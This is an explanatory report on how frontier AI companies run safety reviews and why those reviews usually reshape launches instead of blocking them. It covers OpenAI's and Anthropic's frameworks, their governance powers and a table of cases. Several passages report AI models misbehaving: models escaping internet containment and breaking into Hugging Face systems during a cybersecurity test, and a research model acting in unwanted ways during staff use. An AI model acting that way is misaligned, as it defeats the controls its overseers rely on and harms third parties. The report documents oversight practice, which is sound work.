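# Why frontier safety reviews usually reshape launches rather than block them

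## What is a frontier safety review, and what outcomes can it have?

In a frontier safety review, an AI company tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, judges whether its protections are good enough, and recommends whether and how to release it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies run these reviews themselves, largely under their own rules, and do most of the work between the end of a model's training and its launch.

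Nearly all the reviews on the public record end in a launch. The company adds protections, gives the model to fewer people, or ships it some weeks late, but it almost never cancels. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that it had not used before. Companies may change launches instead of stopping them because that is usually the right response to the risk, because reviewers have only a weak veto, or for both reasons.

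### From the end of training to the launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed public description of one company's procedure. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two main review documents parallel Anthropic's. The details change often, and Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

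A planned launch, more than the end of training, usually triggers a review. OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release. It also reviews any agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) that is a substantial advance, even if only staff will use it. Big changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it, also get a review. The previous model's paperwork normally covers smaller updates.

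A review starts with testing. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version that almost never refuses. This makes it more dangerous than any version customers should get. Every model under review goes through a set of automated tests, and the company sets a warning score for each test in advance. If the results leave doubt, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside firms, or red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find its weak points. The biology tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to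 draw abilities out of a model after it goes on sale.

The reviewers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. Stronger safeguards are triggered when a model reaches the threshold or when the company cannot show that it falls short. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses the High threshold in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it leaves most lesser harms to its other safety work.

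Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the decision. It reads a report on the test results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is cautious, but such caution is fairly easy to maintain as long as a false alarm leads to an extra layer of protection and not a lost product.

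The next part of the review covers safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. OpenAI has its staff list the plausible ways severe harm could come about, match each with one or more safeguards, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective it has to be. The staff can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. They make a separate argument about the risk that the model will do harm without anyone asking it to.

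Almost every launch involves a safeguard called a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads prompts and answers and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It uses the same configuration for its own staff as for the public, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

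Testing a safeguard mostly means trying to get past it. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort red-teamers need to break through, how many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) turn up in public bounty contests, how fast the company patches a known jailbreak, and how easily a tester can repeatedly open new accounts without detection. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards on and look at the score, but it now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

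Much of this happens early. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts building safeguards before any formal finding. It expects that most launches may need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those that protect earlier models. Engineers may therefore have changed a launch before the SAG reviews it, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much of the change came from the review and how much from people anticipating it.

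The results go into a second report, on the safeguards, which must estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example involving a research model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI accepted this residual risk when it gave staff limited access to the model again.

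Once it has both reports, the SAG writes its recommendation, weighing the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI gives the group three options. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. None of these is a flat refusal, since even in the third case the group suggests how to get to a launch. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly let the company deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

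Then someone has to make the final decision on whether to release the model, called the go/no-go decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes this decision, taking the SAG's advice into account, and formally accepts any residual risk.

The last step is the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major launches, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found and why it decided to deploy. If the model is past the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to disclose the safeguards. It may redact or summarize these disclosures. Because the promise covers only deployments, a model that never launches need not have a card, so the public record is probably least complete for the cases where a review had the most effect.

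### Outcomes, from mildest to most severe

A review can end in roughly seven ways.

1. Release unchanged. The model falls short of every threshold, or the safeguards on its predecessor already cover it.
2. Added safeguards. Everyone still gets the model, but with new classifiers, closer monitoring, or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy).
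3. Staged rollout. A small group gets the model first, and the company widens access while it watches for abuse.
4. Restricted access. Only vetted users get the model, or only they get its most dangerous functions. OpenAI's Daybreak, for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, for life scientists, work this way, as 日本時事新聞 reported.
5. Delay. The launch waits for more tests or for unfinished safeguards, and then it happens.
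6. Withholding with a route back. The company holds the model without a date, but names what would have to change before release.
7. Cancellation. The company gives up the launch and names no conditions for reviving it.

The order is approximate. A customer who fails the vetting might well prefer a month's delay for everyone. A single launch can also combine several of these outcomes, such as a delay, a staged release and new classifiers.

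A review reshapes a launch when it lets the launch go ahead with changes such as added safeguards, narrower access, a staged rollout or a later date. It blocks a launch when it stops it with no agreed route to release. A delay that ends in release therefore counts as reshaping, however long it lasts. Cancellation counts as blocking, and an unchanged release counts as neither.

Withholding a model while leaving a route to release is the hardest outcome to classify. It is not a block while the route remains open. It counts as a delay if the company later releases the model, and as a block from the time the company abandons the route. This definition partly explains why blocks are rare, because an executive can nearly always name some condition under which a model might one day ship, and a model could remain unreleased for years with a route that nobody intends to take. But counting every postponement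 as a block would be worse, because a company that waited two weeks for a classifier would appear to have refused to launch, and reviews would seem much tougher than they are.

A review can block a launch only if the company planned to release the model. Companies train many research models that they never sell, and the absence of these models from the market is not evidence of a strict review.

### Public release, staff use and further training

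So far "launch" has meant release to the public, but a company also decides whether its own staff may use a new model and whether to continue training it. It can restrict any one of these three activities without restricting the others.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reported that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next, and that OpenAI may stop training or shelve a release if the evidence falls short. During research, the company relies mainly on isolated computing environments and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model to behave. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so containment protects less and the model's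 behaviour matters more. Public release brings in far more users, some of them malicious, and the company adds investigations after the fact.

Under OpenAI's rules, the threshold a model reaches affects when it needs safeguards. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before public release, and in cybersecurity also before large-scale use by staff. A model at the Critical threshold needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

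The case of the long-running research model involved only a restriction on internal use. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited group of staff was using it under supervision when it began to act in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that can interrupt a session, and then restored limited staff access. A rule that froze everything at once, including training, would have hindered the fix, because further training was part of it.

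A review can also lead to restrictions on training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs went ahead so that researchers could check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems. The restrictions were partly a response to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it was, and the company tied the launch to stronger safeguards rather than cancelling it.

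Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

A review that covers only public launches can miss risks from models used internally. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reported, so even an absolute veto over launches would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI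 training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard.

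## Do the companies' own rules let a review stop a launch?

The companies' rules let a review stop a launch only up to a point. OpenAI's rules forbid releasing a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic had a similar rule until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. But at both companies the reviewers advise, and senior executives judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Someone who thinks a model should not ship has to persuade the chief executive or, failing that, the board.

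The table lists the formal powers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors.

| Rules | Who decides on a launch | Is refusal a listed outcome? | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate | No, but a model past a threshold must wait for sufficient safeguards | The board may reverse the decision |
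| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No, but the company restricts the model until safeguards or substitutes are ready | The board and the Trust hear of the decision before launch |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same two people | No, and the company promises a delay only in narrow cases | The board and the Trust must approve some risk reports |

### Who decides at OpenAI

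None of the SAG's three options is an outright refusal, so a reviewer who believes that no safeguard or release condition would reduce the risk enough has nothing suitable to recommend. OpenAI also wants recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible for most launches, since a six-month delay is unnecessary if a classifier would fix the problem. But it also means that a reviewer who wants to hold back a model has to explain why nothing milder would work.

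OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the same executive can renew. The executive may approve or reject the group's advice, or decide without it. OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", so its members cannot hold up a launch by declining to finish their review.

An override would at least leave a record, because OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

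At OpenAI, only the board can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested model delays. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review. The requests for delay fell short of blocking a launch, but they show that the board's role is more than a formality.

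In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document for regulators, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The document defines serious harm much more broadly than the *Preparedness Framework* does, and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. OpenAI must also write down why it finds the risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that judgment wrong. But for details of who governs deployment, it refers readers back to the appendix that gives the chief executive the final decision.

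Sam Coggins and colleagues reached a harsher verdict in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They examined the framework's text using affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology and design for identifying what an object demands, encourages, allows or refuses. They found that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. This doesn't show how often an executive would do so, but it does rule out the idea that the document alone would prevent a bad launch.

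### From a risk score to a judgment

OpenAI's rules were once closer to a pass mark. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. They would grade it first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could not launch a model that still scored high with safeguards, or further develop one that still scored critical.

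OpenAI defined each grade. In the weapons area, a model was graded medium if it gave better help to people who were already experts, and high if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat. An outsider who saw the second grade could check whether OpenAI had followed its rule.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the second grade with a test of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that this standard is vague enough to fit any level of dangerous capability. That seems right, because reviewers could reasonably approve or reject many models under it, and nobody outside the company could show that they had broken the rule.

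Still, the old pass mark was weaker than it looks, because the second grade came from the rerun capability tests that OpenAI now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, and its score may be much the same whether or not a determined attacker could get past its refusals. OpenAI did intend to test for the worst known case. A vaguer standard may still be better than a precise one if it assesses the right thing, at least if the people applying it are careful.

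OpenAI also expected from the start that the pass mark would reshape launches and stop few of them. It suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be a sufficient safeguard, and it called pausing a "last resort", though one that might be necessary. It also gave two worked examples, one about a highly persuasive model and the other about a forecast of critical ability in cyberattacks. In both, staff add safeguards, the grade comes down, the board does not object and the work goes ahead.

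Some checks on the decision got weaker between the 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's framework. In 2023, OpenAI planned to consult the board when it appointed the SAG, send the board a monthly report, and have qualified outsiders audit the grades. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and brings in outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them and they are available. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, so a model can no longer fail a persuasion threshold.

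### The clause that halts development

One rule in the 2025 framework does require OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three areas, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI wrote the rule. The company had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

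The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" a suitable standard, which it writes itself. As with a launch, the SAG makes a recommendation on any change to the framework, and the chief executive decides. No outsider has to agree that the standard is strict enough. If OpenAI finishes writing it before any model reaches the threshold, no halt is required.

The 2023 version was stricter at this point, at least on paper. It required OpenAI to bring the model's risk, with safeguards, back down from critical to high before developing the model's abilities further. The requirement applied to the model itself, so writing a standard would not have met it.

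Two points favor the newer clause. A separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so the company can't continue by writing a standard without applying it. And nobody in April 2025 could have listed the right protections for a model that did not yet exist, so some promise to work them out later was hard to avoid. But the clause sets no limit on how dangerous a model may become. It requires the company to work out protections first, and after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it continued towards a release with stronger safeguards.

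### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave ordinary teams more power to stop a model in training than the SAG has over a launch. In August, it described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

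OpenAI's launch rules moved somewhat in the same direction in November, when the company introduced safety cases and a review at each step from research to staff use to public release. The new rules include the option to shelve a release, which is closer to an explicit option to refuse a launch than anything the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could recommend under the 2025 framework.

A safety case also requires the people who want to proceed to show that the risk is acceptable, so thin evidence counts against them. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG already had to be confident in the safeguards before it recommended a launch, but the capability thresholds still depended largely on testers finding signs of danger. In September, OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.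 How much safety cases strengthen a review will also depend on who judges them. If the chief executive still does, reviewers will have about the same power as before, even with better arguments.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether a model was far enough below the capability thresholds and, if it was not, whether the ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. The officer's duties included approving launches, so an officer who refused could perhaps have held a model back. Anthropic did not set out what would happen if the two disagreed. The board and the Trust received the decision, the underlying report and any feedback before the company went ahead, but they did not have to approve the decision.

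If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic first had to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place. It could block some answers, make its monitoring more sensitive, or send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. Where several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. It would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one only if no interim measure worked, and the withdrawn model could return once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to withdraw a model.

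This is a procedure for reshaping launches. It allows the company to stop a launch only as a last step, which the company wrote in advance that it was unlikely to reach. OpenAI's request for "non-disruptive" advice also fits reshaping launches better than stopping them. It is therefore unsurprising that reviews under either policy seldom ended in a refusal.

Anthropic was firmer about training. If it could not yet protect a model's weights to the ASL-3 standard, it would pause training of any model at least as capable. The company could still change the standard, and shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop in version 2.2. Such changes did need the board's approval and consultation with the Trust, though, which is more than OpenAI requires for changes to the *Preparedness Framework*.

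### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a general promise to hold back models until adequate safeguards were in place, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to taking those industry-wide steps alone.

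Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, keeps a narrower promise to delay. It covers only "highly capable" models, a category set well above the old thresholds. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. The company will delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can match them.

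The two promises leave a large gap. Neither applies if several companies have such models and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely outcome. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it clarified in version 3.1 after readers asked about the wording, and it commits to strongly consider pausing in cases the two promises don't cover. But a reviewer who wants a delay can no longer point to a rule that requires one.

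Anthropic's first reason for the change was that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Its results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. The company treated models that might have crossed a threshold as if they had, but the uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

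It also pointed out that governments had moved slowly and that politics had turned towards competition and growth. It doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

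Anthropic also considered keeping the promise but defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. OpenAI's halt clause leaves that option open. Dropping a promise in public is more honest than keeping it by lowering the standard, but either way the review can no longer hold back a model.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the old promise was less binding than it looked.

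That's true, but it proves less than it seems. A company can break or revise any voluntary promise, but the embarrassment of doing so gives the promise some force. Anthropic itself says the old policy pushed it to build the ASL-3 safeguards by requiring them for launch. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops and reckless rivals race ahead, has not happened yet, so it gave up the rule before the rule had put it at much of a disadvantage. The argument that some standards were impossible to meet is better, since a promise that nobody can keep will probably be broken at the worst moment. But that was a better reason to change the highest levels than to drop the general principle.

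Anthropic has replaced the promise with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, where it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. As GovAI noted, this gives the company a way to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Anthropic can now conclude in a review that the danger is serious and still launch, which would have been odd under the old policy.

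Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over external reviews of these reports. According to Anthropic, the Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Unless the Trust requests one, an external review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

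The timing limits what these reviewers can do. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before sharing it with the board and the Trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require it. For now, a critical review could embarrass the company and perhaps affect the next launch, and the Trust could use its influence over the board, but the reviewers cannot hold back a model.

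### When a rival releases with weaker safeguards

Both companies have also kept the option to lower their own standards if a competitor behaves worse. Their reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already pose. If a rival has already released a model with a dangerous ability and poor safeguards, a second such model may add little risk.

If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it can adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the other developer's level, but not from lowering them to just above it.

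Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, but the condition was easier to meet. A rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold soon without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then reduce its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The 2026 rewrite made the argument from marginal risk more central but also harder to use quietly. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This is the only case in which people outside management must approve a decision to go ahead with a model, and so could refuse. How much this limits the executives depends on who decides whether marginal risk played a major part. Their own experts draft the report and could presumably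 rest it on other grounds.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have written refusal to launch into their rules more clearly, or at least in plainer words. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta said that it would not release a model in its high-risk class and would stop developing one in its critical class. Under both rules, work could continue if safeguards reduced the risk enough. Even so, Meta named "do not release" as an outcome, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

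Google DeepMind's framework of the same year allowed a model that had reached one of its capability thresholds to go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. This formally gives that body a veto, but the veto's strength depends on who the members are and how free they are to disagree with the people running the product.

Elon Musk's company xAI set a numerical limit. Its 2025 risk management framework allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. A figure like this is easy to check and leaves executives less room for interpretation than "sufficiently minimize" does. But as with OpenAI's old score, a company can pass by training the model to do well on the test. Clear rules evidently don't guarantee good practice overall, since the Future of Life Institute's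 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and Mistral.

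## How often have reviews blocked, delayed or changed a launch?

Safety reviews have often changed a launch and sometimes delayed one, but a clear case of a blocked launch is hard to find. The table lists well-documented cases from 2019 to December 2026. In ten of them, a company went ahead after adding safeguards, narrowing access or waiting. Only one, a voice-cloning system from Meta, might count as a block. Companies publish no register of these decisions, so any such list will miss some. The table also omits routine updates that ship unchanged, so it cannot show how often a review finds a problem.

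| Model | What the developer found or feared | What changed | Delay | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Convincing text, open to misuse | Four releases, smallest model first | 9 months | Fully public since November 2019 |
| First Claude (Anthropic, spring 2022) | A launch might start a race | Safety research came first | Up to a year | In use by March 2023, since replaced |
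| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | Risk of misuse | Meta kept back the model and code | Open-ended | Meta later offered a successor, Audiobox |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | Risk of impersonation | Only a few partners could clone voices | About 21 months to broader access | Approved customers can clone voices with newer models |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | It can copy a speaker's voice | Nothing, as Microsoft planned no product | None | Research project |
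| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Might need ASL-3 protection | ASL-3 safeguards | None announced | Launched, since replaced |
| Open-weight models (OpenAI, July 2025) | High-risk areas needed more tests | Extra safety testing | About 3 weeks | Public since August 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Might be High in biology | First use of High safeguards for biology | None announced | Launched July 2025 |
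| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google, August 2025) | Early warning level for weapons knowledge | Filters, monitoring and account bans | None announced | Launched August 2025 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Might be High in biology | High safeguards | None announced | Launched, since replaced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Might be High in cybersecurity | Monitoring, weaker model for risky requests, vetted access | None announced | Launched, since replaced |
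| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Limited access or temporary withdrawal | Varied | Launched or restored by July 2026 |
| Unnamed prototype (OpenAI, July 2026) | It broke into another company's systems | OpenAI deactivated it | None | Encrypted, with restricted access |
| Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Full hacking abilities for vetted users only | A few weeks | Launched as GPT-6 Astra |

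The count of ten leaves out VALL-E 2, because Microsoft had no plans to release it, and the unnamed prototype, because OpenAI says it never intended to release it. It also leaves out Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, because the US government influenced what happened to them.

Five of the ten changed launches involved a known delay. The three delays that began before 2025 lasted roughly nine months or more, and the two since then lasted weeks. Companies can now reuse existing safeguards, so they probably need less time to prepare a launch. Delays also cost them much more money than before.

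### GPT-2 and the first Claude

When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it worried about misuse. It released the second in May, the third in August and the full model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the time between releases let the company study risks and benefits as the models grew.

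Much of what researchers learned in those months was discouraging. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. In August, OpenAI thought that a tool for detecting machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. In November, its own detector was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI considered too low for the tool to be used alone, but the company released the full model anyway.

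OpenAI had some good reasons to release the full GPT-2 model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. The staged release produced useful research and a public detector, but in November OpenAI released the same model it had held back in February.

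Similarly, Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. By March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, as it explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast that the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Because this worry was about how rivals would react rather than a dangerous ability that testers had found, the delay was closer to a strategic decision than to a modern safety review.

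In both cases, other developers' progress removed much of the reason to wait. This is the argument from marginal risk, which OpenAI and Anthropic wrote into their rules years later. A delay based on this argument will end once rivals catch up, whether or not anyone has made the model safer.

### Voice cloning

OpenAI's Voice Engine can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it with the voices of professional actors in two products: ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers from November.

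The company was much slower to let customers copy voices of their own choosing. In March 2024 it gave this function to a small group of partners and held off on a wide release. OpenAI did not promise that a wide release would follow, but it wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that any broad launch should include a check that the original speaker had agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy. It also wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

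The abilities of a newer model, GPT-4o, seem to have replaced Voice Engine, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. But the cloning function did reach the market. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to it for business customers that OpenAI considers eligible. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, the speaker now has to record a set phrase of consent, and the voice in the sample has to match that recording. This is close to the check the company asked for in 2024, so the wait did lead to a safer product.

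Meta's Voicebox is the best candidate for a blocked launch. Meta announced it in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code because of "the potential risks of misuse", according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Meta said this was its position "at this time", which left open a later release. It later built Audiobox on the same work and let the public clone voices with it for free, with some restrictions, VentureBeat reported. If this was a block, it kept one model from release but only delayed public access to the model's capabilities.

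Microsoft called VALL-E 2, which also copies voices, "purely a research project" and had no plans to turn it into a product or open it to the public, perhaps because of worries about misuse. Since no launch was planned, it doesn't clearly count as another block.

Other developers have since filled much of the gap. xAI sells voice cloning in most of the United States. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice-cloning model that anyone can download. It warns about fraud and impersonation, and urges anyone who builds a product with the model to consider safeguards such as checking the speaker's consent. The companies that held back probably gave banks and the public some time to adapt, but they did not stop the technology from becoming available.

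### Two delays to OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI prepared its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it on their own computers. The company can't withdraw those copies, ban a user or force anyone to keep a classifier switched on. This rules out most of the usual ways to reshape a launch, so more depends on testing before release.

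OpenAI first planned to launch its open-weight model in June. Chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). By 12 July, about a week before the new date, he had postponed it again, this time for safety testing, with extra attention to "high-risk areas". He did not know how long the testing would take. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research for the project, stressed that the company could not retire the model once it was out, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

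The "indefinite" delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). Anyone counting outcomes in mid-July would have recorded the model as withheld with no release date, which is a good reason to be careful with any launch still on hold.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Between May and August 2025, three companies added safeguards to new models and launched them because they could not be confident that the models were below the level of concern for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the first of these launches, Claude Opus 4.

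OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results pointed in different directions:

- SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, asked the agent ten very hard questions that depended on finding the right scientific papers. It got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
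- On 350 questions about laboratory problems with viruses, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
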